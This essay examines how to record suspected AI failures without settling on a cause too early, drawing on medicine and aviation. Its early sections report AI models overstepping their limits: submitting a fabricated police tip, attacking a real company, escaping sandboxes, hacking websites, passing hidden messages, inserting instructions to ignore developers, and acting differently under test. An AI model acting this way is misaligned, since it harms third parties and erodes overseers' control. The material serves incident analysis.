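# Recording suspected AI failures without premature conclusions

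## Suspected AI failures and the records made of them

An incident record is a document, updated over time, that sets out what its keepers know about one suspected failure of an AI system. A failure is "suspected" until someone establishes that the system malfunctioned or acted against its instructions. AI developers, businesses that use AI systems, outside testers and the editors of public databases all keep such records. A record normally covers what happened, who or what it affected and what anyone did about it. It eventually names a cause as well, often with less evidence than there is for the other entries.

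On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The form included the model's made-up claim that the sender had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH), Anthropic had set the model to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Those instructions did not rule out sending forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

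Suppose three people record an incident in which a model used a form to submit a tip about a murder case, and the tip included a fabricated witness. The first writes "the model disobeyed", because its instructions banned destructive submissions and a fabricated witness in a murder case is arguably destructive. The second writes "the prompt was bad", because whoever wrote the list in the instructions thought of logins and purchases but forgot about forms. The third copies down the text of the tip, the time and the instructions, and enters the cause as "unknown". All three have the same facts, but the first entry would lead someone to retrain the model, the second to add a sentence to the instructions, and the third to go back to the evidence.

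The entry can also change as the story travels. The tip appeared in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The same report, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) makes clear, disclosed a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. UA.News, in *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, ran the two together. In its account Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to fill in forms up to the last step and never send them, and the police tip follows as an instance. Anyone working from that version would write "the model disobeyed" and have a source for it. (UA.News also dates Anthropic's notice to the police to 8 October; the police gave 7 October.)

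### From log to investigation

Software writes system logs automatically as it runs, whether or not anyone suspects a failure. For an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, the most useful log is the transcript, the stored sequence of its inputs, outputs, written reasoning and tool calls. In a review of break-ins by its models during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude itself then reviewed those and found the four incidents that the company already knew about. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, and staff found its transcripts only while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

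An incident record begins when someone decides that a stretch of log deserves its own file. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review and sort by how much investigation it needs. Human reports matter alongside automated monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative-AI cloud services.

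An incident report is a dated version of the record sent to someone else, such as a regulator or the public. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, notified the police on 7 October and published its account on 9 October. A report may go out while its author is still investigating the cause. OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, and the European Commission initially asks only for a likely cause in its reporting template.

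A full investigation needs more than the transcript to reconstruct what happened and why. Sidhu and colleagues add changes to the system's permissions, as well as organisational evidence such as documented safeguards, design changes after release and how people approved decisions, since a gap in procedure may have contributed too. Other organisations may also hold relevant logs. The Philadelphia police found the submission in their own site's tip records after Anthropic told them about it, and an investigator would want both Anthropic's records and theirs.

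Who writes each document depends mostly on who has access to the information. The developer holds the training history and the transcripts of its own tests, so it can write the fullest record, but it also has an interest in how that record presents events. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the manual of a public collection of AI incidents, warn that primary sources can be authoritative about what an institution did while "remaining self-protective about responsibility". The deployer, the organisation using the system, knows the setting and hears the complaints. An evaluator such as METR records the tests it runs and may depend on the developer for other information. Database editors work afterwards from published sources. Regulators mostly receive reports, and whether they can investigate depends on the law. At a workshop of the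 US standards agency NIST, Turri (2026) suggested in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* a mandatory repository under federal oversight, so that someone could investigate first-hand, validated reports.

### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues found that the definitions were still inconsistent. The main dispute is over harm.

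In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". An incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead to an incident, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Laws define even narrower categories.

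The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a broader definition of an incident than the OECD. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, an "alleged harm or near harm event" is enough if an AI system is "implicated" in it, and the harm may be to people, property or the environment. Near harm is the guide's term for a near miss, an event that could have caused harm if something independent of the AI system had not prevented it. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down does not usually qualify. The false police tip probably meets the AIID's definition but not the OECD's. It hurt nobody, so under the OECD's wording it is a hazard at most. An AIID editor could call it near harm, since whatever sent the tip to spam was apparently on the police side, though another editor might doubt that a vague, anonymous tip would readily have harmed anyone.

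"Alleged" lets an editor open an entry before a court, a regulator or the developer has confirmed anything. The database records publicly documented allegations and, as Atherton and McGregor put it, does not independently adjudicate every factual claim. That is not a licence to enter rumours, because at least one source must clearly support the date, system, mechanism and harm. But it does mean that a count of AIID entries is a count of allegations that passed an editorial test. (The AIID also uses "incident report" in a sense of its own, for a news article or other source that editors attach to an entry.)

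To call a system "implicated", the editor still has to make a causal judgement about whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. According to the guide, finding that AI was involved proves neither a technical defect nor sole responsibility. An entry can therefore say that the AI played a part and still leave open why it behaved as it did.

### Observations, hypotheses and causes

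An observation is a statement of what someone saw, logged or measured, with its source but no explanation of why it happened. An example is "The police site received this text at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to the police." The statement "The model lied to the police" goes beyond observation because lying implies an intention that no log recorded.

A hypothesis is a candidate explanation of the observations, stated so that further evidence could count against it. "The prompt was bad" becomes a hypothesis when someone restates it as "Haiku 4.5 sent the form because no instruction forbade it, and would have stopped if one had." The Tribune, in *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, reports that Haiku 4.5 submitted a different form despite an instruction to stop before submission. A missing instruction therefore cannot explain all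 of the model's form submissions, though it might still explain the police tip. UA.News relays another possible explanation from Anthropic, that in several cases the model sent a form while expecting one more confirmation page. That would be a misreading of the website rather than disobedience, and it can be tested, because the model should then stop correctly on sites that do have such a page.

A contributing factor is a condition that made the event more likely or worse without being its only cause. Live web access and the random choice of pages are obvious ones in Philadelphia. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts such factors into system factors (choices in design and development), contextual factors (the tools and content the agent meets) and cognitive errors (flaws in how the agent takes in information or decides). For example, if an agent follows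 malicious text hidden on a web page, the page is a contextual factor, the developer's weak filtering of inputs is a system factor, and treating the text as a command is a cognitive error. Cognitive errors are the most immediate of the three, but the paper treats them as a result of the other two. It also acknowledges that system and contextual factors are sometimes hard to tell apart.

The root cause is the cause an investigator considers fundamental, on the view that removing it would keep the event from recurring. A successful fix does not by itself identify the root cause. Anthropic has built tools that detect and block unsafe web actions, and it says they stopped all the reported cases in testing. A tool like that would block the form regardless of why the model tried to send it.

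Records can easily present a contributing factor as the whole cause. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes Claude's access to the real systems of three organisations to "misconfigured test environments". Misconfiguration can explain how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on. The Decoder reports that in the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and never stopped of its own accord.

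### Why the cause is hard to establish

An engineer can usually reproduce a fault in ordinary software by feeding in the same input, trace it to a line of code, change the line and check that the fault has gone, though timing bugs are a well-known exception. Each of these steps is harder with a language model.

Runs with the same setup can differ, because a model normally picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, and a small early difference can change what an agent does later. The Opus 4.7 runs all ended in an attack, but in two of them the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A record based on one of those two would suggest a different explanation from a record based on the others. Because runs vary, a single rerun in which the model behaves well proves little.

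There is usually no faulty line of code to find, either. Training adjusts a vast number of numerical weights, and a tendency can come from rewards that nobody meant to give. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*, an OpenAI technical report found that OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. The models had been leaving each other messages since May. Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. In cases like these, the cause may lie in training that took place months before the event, which the transcript of the event does not record. Turri lists data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident among the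 points where things can go wrong.

Behaviour also depends on context, including the investigation itself. Anthropic's alignment researchers note that a model may act differently if it recognises a situation as a test. For their main case studies, they chose transcripts in which the model did not say it recognised a test, but they considered this far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition. They treat explaining why a model acted as it did as a separate task from finding a striking transcript.

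Outsiders may also lack access to the evidence they need. In September 2026 the research lab Transluce reported crude and apparently failed attempts by AI agents to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. The behaviour was consistent with activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that the lab could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI. An outsider may see the traffic that reaches a server, but only whoever ran the agent has the transcript that would show whose agent sent it. Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details, though this also limits what an outside editor can check. Anthropic left out the names of affected organisations and gave less detail about each case, both at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

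### How many suspected failures there are

The best-known figure comes from *Scoop*, an Axios article in which Mills (2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Its unnamed sources said the total could grow well beyond that. Although the headline uses the term "security incidents", the count covers more loosely defined episodes in which a frontier model (one of the most capable) took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox (a sealed test environment), hijacking websites or trying to get around monitors.

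The total includes episodes from both internal tests and real-world use, and counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the tests resembled red-teaming, in which a company tries to make a model misbehave. Most of the episodes so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, so most would not be incidents under the OECD's definition.

The number is large partly because companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could not solve the task without escaping, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

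The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated occurrences of the same failure should count once or many times. Fried and Sabin describe one of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, in which an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore developer messages into its own working summaries. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries and disclosed them as a single incident. Counting them once is reasonable if they share a cause, which an investigation has to establish.

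## Why records settle on one cause too early

An investigation can also find that what looked like one failure was several. In early August 2025, users of Claude began complaining that its answers had got worse. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the model. (A postmortem is a report a software team writes after something has gone wrong.) Anthropic gave dates for each fault and figures for how far one of them spread, so readers can compare what people believed at each stage with what was happening on the servers.

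### Three faults behind one complaint

The oldest was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming option that allowed much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent.

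On 25 August Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. Models on those servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault dates from 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both), when Anthropic deployed new code for choosing each token, the word or piece of a word that a model adds next to its text. The new code triggered a dormant bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable token from the choice.

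What a user saw depended on the model, where they bought access to it and partly on luck. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. The corruption and the compiler bug affected neither platform. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too, so one person could get repeated poor responses while a colleague noticed nothing. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

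Even the size of the problem depended on what one counted. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. That figure and the 0.8 per cent of requests are both correct, but quoting only one of them would make the problem seem either widespread or negligible.

No single fault explains all the complaints, so a search for one cause was bound to mislead. A bad deployment on 25 August could not have caused complaints from early August. The routing error could have, but it could not have caused the Thai characters or the trouble with Haiku 3.5, since it involved only Sonnet 4. Anyone insisting on a single cause would have had to dismiss some of the evidence as noise, which was a reasonable hypothesis at the time. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from normal variation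 in feedback, and its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic's public notices followed the same pattern. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the software developer Willison, quotes an early notice that attributed the trouble with Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August to an update, since reversed, to the software that runs the models. The dates match the corruption fault, so the notice was probably right about Opus, but the routing error was by then more than three weeks old. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running status page, listed "two separate issues". Three days later it added another model to the second issue and announced that Anthropic had found the root causes, but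 the postmortem of 17 September listed three issues.

Anthropic became less certain about one entry. It first stated on its status page, without qualification, that the second issue, apparently the compiler bug, had affected some Sonnet 4 requests. By the time of the postmortem, engineers had tried at length to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and failed, and Anthropic wrote only that the bug "could have" affected that model.

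In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another month of complaints to three changes to its products: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic also believes the discarded reasoning explains a seemingly separate complaint that customers were reaching their usage limits too fast. The number of complaints therefore may not match the number of causes.

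### What the form has room for

The headings in a document template can push writers towards a single cause. O'Reilly's *How to write a postmortem document* suggests summary, impact, timeline, root cause, action items and appendix. It also says people can include whatever they want, so the root cause section is optional. Still, leaving that section blank makes the document look unfinished, and the singular "cause" encourages writers to name only one.

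Google's published template, which many other companies have seen, is more careful. *Example Postmortem* fills it in for an invented 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search engine. The template has fields for a summary, the impact, root causes, the trigger, the resolution, how staff detected the problem, action items (tasks with an owner), lessons learned, a timeline and supporting information. The lessons include a list of near misses headed "Where we got lucky".

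Google's "Root causes" field is plural, and its example has more than one cause. Someone discovers a new sonnet, traffic rises 88-fold, and people search for a word that appears nowhere else in Shakespeare. Each failed search leaks a little of the servers' resources. The leak had always existed, but nobody noticed it at normal traffic. An engineer who could record only one cause would have to choose between the traffic and the leak, and one who chose the traffic would buy more servers and leave the leak in place. Google's separate field for the trigger makes this mistake less likely.

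The template has no field for explanations that the team considered and rejected, or for how sure the team is. This hardly matters in the invented outage, because an engineer finds a "smoking gun" in the logs 24 minutes after the trouble starts and confirms it in the code. Anthropic's engineers had no such clear, early evidence of the compiler bug. A checklist in Google's *Postmortem Culture* can also let teams stop too soon. It requires root-cause analysis detailed enough "to drive action item planning", and a team can have a cause and a list of tasks well before it has ruled out the alternatives.

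To find contributing factors, a footnote in the template recommends the "5 whys", in which a team asks why the failure happened, then why that cause arose, and so on about five times. Health services around the world also teach the method, but Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, notes that its popularity does not rest on evidence that it works. The Claude case shows its weakness. A team that asked why an answer was poor would find that the request went to the wrong server. If they then asked why so many requests went there on 31 August, they would find that engineers had changed how they spread traffic. Both answers are correct, but these questions would never lead the team to the corruption or the compiler bug.

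### Anchoring, hindsight and premature closure

A better form would not stop the person filling it in from settling on a cause too early. Most of the research on this habit comes from medicine, where a diagnosis is also an inference from symptoms to a cause. Premature closure means accepting one explanation and no longer looking for others, although the evidence has not ruled them out. Anchoring, a related error, means giving too much weight to the first explanation or piece of information. In an AI incident, the anchor may be a headline, a colleague's guess or the model's account of why it acted.

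*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) is the study people usually cite. The researchers collected 100 diagnostic errors involving specialists in internal medicine, drawn from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records and interviewed the doctors where they could, looking for contributing factors that were either cognitive (how the doctor gathered or interpreted information) or system-related (such as poor procedures or communication).

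Seven of the 100 cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers found 548 factors, or 5.9 per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 per cent of all the cases and system-related factors to 65 per cent. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports that 28 per cent of the same cases involved only cognitive factors and 19 per cent only system-related ones. With the seven no-fault cases excluded, that leaves 46 per cent with both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

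The number of factors a study reports depends partly on the form its researchers use. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* assigned every misdiagnosis to exactly one category, so each was recorded with only one root cause. It acknowledges that errors often have several causes, and that overconfidence, for example, may lead to premature closure. If Graber and colleagues had used the same rule, their average would have been one factor per case instead of nearly six.

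Later studies of other patients and doctors had similar results. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 patients in Swiss hospitals and found diagnostic errors in 52. In 40 of these, a doctor had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. A pilot study with trainee doctors, *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, found that anchoring was associated with slower diagnosis and premature closure. The simulation let researchers study the reasoning as it happened, but anchoring and premature closure are so similar that an observer might score one lapse as both.

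A more serious objection concerns hindsight, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. Graber and colleagues selected cases that had already turned out to be errors. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how knowing the outcome affects reviewers. They gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of biases to look for. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases in the half of cases where the outcome implied a correct diagnosis, and 3.45 in the half where it implied an error. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Agreement scores for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, which is close to zero agreement.

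Premature closure may still be real, but its rank in a table compiled after the fact deserves little weight. The same distortion probably affects reviews of AI incidents. An engineer who knows that an agent went on to attack a real company is likely to find more warning signs in its transcript than one who doesn't know how the run ended.

Researchers also disagree about how much biases matter. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, report that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, whereas helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. They consider gaps in knowledge the main problem, which is hard to reconcile with the 2005 finding that such gaps were uncommon. Several of them also worked on the hindsight study, so their 2016 paper is not independent of it. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019)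 replies that there is substantial evidence that biases contribute to errors. It also points out that doctors rarely document the steps of their reasoning, so a reviewer has to guess where it went wrong. For someone who keeps incident records, the finding about teaching means that a warning to beware of anchoring is unlikely to achieve much by itself.

### Words that contain a cause

Some words put a cause into a record before anyone has investigated. The evidence for this comes from examples rather than experiments. "Lied" is one such word, as the Philadelphia tip showed. "Hallucinated" is another. It places the fault in the model, though it seems more neutral because people use it for any false or invented output from a language model. In the Claude case, the compiler bug made a later step lose the most probable token after the model had calculated its probabilities. If someone had recorded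 the resulting nonsense as a hallucination, engineers would have looked for the fault in the model's calculation, which had worked.

A customer's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), complains that Opus 4.1 lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words and "hallucinated wildly". The detail about the document is useful because someone could check it and try to repeat it. But "hallucinated wildly" could refer to corrupted output, the lost context, or the ordinary mistakes Opus 4.1 made when it was working normally.

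"Misconfiguration" sounds more technical but has a similar problem. When Anthropic uses it for the fault that produced the Thai characters, readers learn that a setting was wrong, but not who chose it, why it seemed right or why the tests before deployment missed it. The postmortem also mentions a performance optimisation that gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, and the company has since added tests for unexpected characters. If the entry had stopped at "misconfiguration", the setting would have been corrected but no tests would have been added.

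Recording "user error" closes a case even faster, because it leaves the organisation with nothing to repair. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting in March 2026, it told users in the product and later added notices showing how to change it back. Most people kept the default, and some complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. A support agent could have recorded those complaints as user error, since the customers could have changed the setting and had not. Anthropic itself called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

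Everyday words can be as good as technical ones. In the same episode, users called Claude forgetful and repetitive. This fairly described its behavior and was a rather good fit for the bug that discarded earlier reasoning. It would have misled people only if they had taken "forgetful" to be a trait of the model.

### When the symptoms stop

When a fix works, people tend to take it as proof of the cause, and the compiler bug shows how that can go wrong. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks tokens, was zero. At that setting, the model should always pick the most probable token. The engineers added a workaround for this case.

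In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers found what seemed to be the explanation. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the steps could differ on which token was most probable. The engineers fixed the mismatch and then removed the workaround because, Anthropic writes, "we believed we'd solved the root cause". The mismatch was a real bug, but the workaround had also been hiding a second one, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. During the eight months the workaround was in place, the lack of symptoms was equally consistent with one bug or two.

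Inferring a cause from a fix is harder when several fixes are made close together. Anthropic reversed the faulty configuration on 2 September and deployed the routing fix on 4 September. It also withdrew the new token-selection code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, without having reproduced the compiler bug there. If Sonnet 4 users stopped complaining in mid-September, that would not show whether the compiler bug had ever affected them. Teams also tend to act when complaints peak, and complaints that come and go would fall after a peak even without a fix.

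Doctors face the same problem when they treat a patient before they have a diagnosis. Mull's case review in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine* lists such early treatment among the factors that raise the risk of diagnostic error. One likely reason is that a patient who improves on antibiotics seems to have had an infection, even if the antibiotics did nothing. The review also lists "diagnostic momentum", in which a tentative label comes to seem more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next. The same can happen to a note that reads "fixed by rollback" as people copy it.

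### Blame and the wish to be finished

People also have reasons to want a record to name a particular cause, or any cause. According to Google, blaming engineers by name in postmortems makes them afraid of public shame, and they may hide facts that the investigation needs. Google's invented example of a bad postmortem blames one employee alone for an outage and refers to "careless ignorance". Turri suggests an anonymous reporting channel for AI incidents so that engineers can describe failures in detail without fear of repercussions.

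Organisations also protect themselves. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes hospital teams that stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", one that everyone involved can accept and that leaves out anything the hospital could not or would not change. Rank, report deadlines and the wish to preserve working relationships all encourage this, and disciplinary and legal proceedings continue whatever the hospital says about avoiding blame. Teams then treat the finished report as the goal, when it should be the starting point for learning.

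Publicity can push an organisation to explain a failure quickly, sometimes for good reasons. Google recommends prompt postmortems because memories are fresh and because readers who have to wait will imagine their own explanations. Claude's users did this. The blogger with the 7,000-word document noted that Anthropic had tightened its usage limits on 28 August and suspected that the company had either broken something in its haste or deliberately lowered quality to save capacity. The routing error had begun more than three weeks earlier, but the suspicion was plausible because complaints jumped the day after the limits changed.

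On 9 September, while its investigation was still open, Anthropic denied that it ever intentionally degrades its models. The company could know its own intentions, but it also had the most to lose from the accusation, and outsiders couldn't check the denial. The blogger rightly asked for change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. The postmortem supplied much of this eight days after the denial, and its detail does more for Anthropic's credibility than the denial did.

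People also settle on one cause too early because they want to close the ticket. Google rewards engineers for completing the tasks that come out of postmortems, using a leaderboard and small gifts for those who complete the most. This is sensible, because the repairs never happen if a company rewards only the writing of postmortems. But a leaderboard that counts completed tasks could favour causes with quick remedies, because adding an alert counts as much as a redesign unless someone weights the tasks.

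### The case against root causes, and the reply

Some critics blame the idea of a root cause itself. Root cause analysis is the standard method for investigating serious incidents in hospitals. Peerally and colleagues argue that its name implies a single cause, or at most a few, and so leads investigators to produce a simple linear story. They describe a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation. The investigation found that there had been two lenses in the room, one of them brought in by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital introduced a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another patient received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen.

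That investigation named more than one cause, but both lay within a few minutes and metres of the mistake, and nobody seems to have established why a competent person would pick up the wrong lens. Identifying several root causes helps only if investigators look far enough beyond the mistake itself. The remedies were also of the kind that Peerally and colleagues consider weak, such as reminders, rather than changes in equipment or systems. They cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45 to 70 per cent of the actions that such investigations recommend.

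Two of their other criticisms apply to AI almost unchanged. Investigators usually study one incident in one organisation, so they miss patterns that would appear across many. Responsibility also often lies with "many hands", including suppliers the hospital does not control. With the compiler bug, for example, Anthropic could avoid the faulty shortcut but had to work with the compiler's engineers to get the bug fixed. A business that only uses Claude could not have done either of these things.

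Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain many small flaws and that a serious accident requires several of them to combine. Each of these flaws is necessary but not sufficient on its own, so he considered it an error to single one out as the root cause. He thought people do so because of a social need to place blame, rather than a technical understanding of failure.

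Supporters of naming causes reply that it gets things fixed. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017) defends root cause analysis against criticism from Peerally and colleagues, who themselves call it a promising approach that has not delivered enough. The best example comes from Google, where engineers reran a failed job for retiring a rack of servers. The rerun produced an empty list of machines, the software treated the empty list as "no filter", and within minutes it had wiped the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. The engineers then spent several weeks adding checks to their automation, and Google says these made a similar incident three years later far smaller. This is a single case reported by the company that made the repairs, but the link between cause and remedy is specific enough to be believable.

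Naming causes in a standard way also lets an organisation count them. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New software versions triggered 37 per cent of the outages and configuration changes another 31 per cent, a strong argument for releasing both more gradually. The most common root causes were "software" (41 per cent), failures in the development process (20 per cent) and "complex system behaviors" (17 per cent). Peerally and colleagues also want this sort of analysis across incidents, but it requires shared categories, which bring back the pressure to enter a cause. "Complex system behaviors" is arguably the category people choose for the kind of failure Cook describes when they have to pick from a fixed list.

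Much of the disagreement disappears if a record may hold several causes. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer of Google, in *Postmortem Action Items* (2017), advise teams to plan remedies for every root cause and every system that contributed to an outage. The remaining disagreement is over how much a team must know before it records a cause. The critics have the stronger argument on this point, because a team can make a repair before it is certain of the cause. Anthropic's engineers had to find the failing operation before they could replace the faulty shortcut with an exact method. But on Sonnet 4 they withdrew the suspect code without reproducing the bug, and recorded that the bug might have affected that model.

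## Writing down what was observed

A record that leaves the cause open is useful only if its other entries are good enough to test explanations against later. Public databases rarely have such entries. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their incidents from news articles, so their data lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools. An organisation that ran the system can keep better records, but only if its staff write down what they saw before they explain it, and keep their observations separate from their explanations afterwards.

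### How aviation separates facts from analysis

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has detailed rules for this in Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (current edition 2024). A final report on an accident has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. Investigators should analyse only information that they have already set out in the factual part. If they have no information on one of the standard topics, they should say so under its heading.

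ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) explains which details belong in the factual part of a report and which belong in the analysis. The history of the flight should show how the accident happened without analyzing why. If there was a fire, the factual part covers whether it started in the air or after impact and how well the extinguishers worked. The fire's origin and what ignited it usually belong in the analysis, because investigators have to infer them.

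The manual also bars the words "appeared", "seemed" and "presumed" from the factual part. One of its bad examples is "Damage to the aircraft appeared to be the result of impact loading". This sentence infers a cause, and its cautious wording makes the inference easier to overlook. The factual part should describe the damage, and the analysis can then argue that the impact produced it.

One of ICAO's two main reasons for the separation is that readers should be able to check the reasoning. In its manual, ICAO tells investigators to write for an intelligent but uninformed reader who will use the facts to test the conclusions. An investigator who thinks the weather obviously played no part should say so, but should also give enough information about the weather for the reader to confirm it. ICAO also forbids new facts in the analysis, so an investigator cannot add a convenient detail there to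 support an argument.

Separating facts from analysis also makes it easier to keep a report from being used to assign blame. Under ICAO's Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and ICAO warns that people may be reluctant to cooperate in future if investigation records end up in court or disciplinary proceedings. ICAO gives governments the option of letting courts use the factual part of a report but not use the analysis, conclusions or recommendations to apportion blame. That would be hard to do if every paragraph mixed facts with analysis.

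In an example about a wet runway, the ICAO manual removes blame by replacing "the flight crew's mismanagement of the aircraft's airspeed" with a statement that the aircraft crossed the runway threshold 16 knots above its reference landing speed. ICAO gives this as advice on wording causes, but it works even better for facts, since anyone with the flight data can check the 16 knots. Another of the manual's rewrites, "the known and uncorrected lack of runway drainage", is not as good because it still blames whoever knew about the problem.

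These are reasons for the separation, not evidence that it makes investigations more accurate. The four-part format is also only a recommendation, which governments may adapt, and it doesn't ensure that people read the whole report. In *Removal of Causes in Final Reports*, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations complains that reports can run to hundreds of pages and that a paragraph headed "causes" is often the only text anyone reads. Pilots have an interest in this because such paragraphs often concern them, but the complaint is plausible. If an AI incident record included a careless one-line cause, people would probably often read only that line, however careful the observations were.

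### A template for AI incidents

Sidhu and colleagues propose a similar separation for AI. Their paper of July 2026 includes a reporting template that puts five principles into practice:

- **Iterative.** The reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the body that receives them uses an ID to link them.
- **Pragmatic.** An initial report should request only what a reporter can reasonably provide. Detailed technical information can follow.
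- **Epistemically transparent.** Reporters state whether their inputs are known, estimated or unknown.
- **Unambiguous.** Precise questions help reporters work out which information is relevant, for instance by suggesting factors to consider.
- **Analysable.** Software can read the reports, so researchers can classify the incidents in more detail and compare them.

The form begins with the type of report and the reporter's name, affiliation and role, such as developer, deployer or user. It then has fields for three dates: when the incident first occurred, when someone first detected it, and when the systems believed to have contributed to it were working normally again. For each date, the reporter ticks "known", "estimated" or "unknown".

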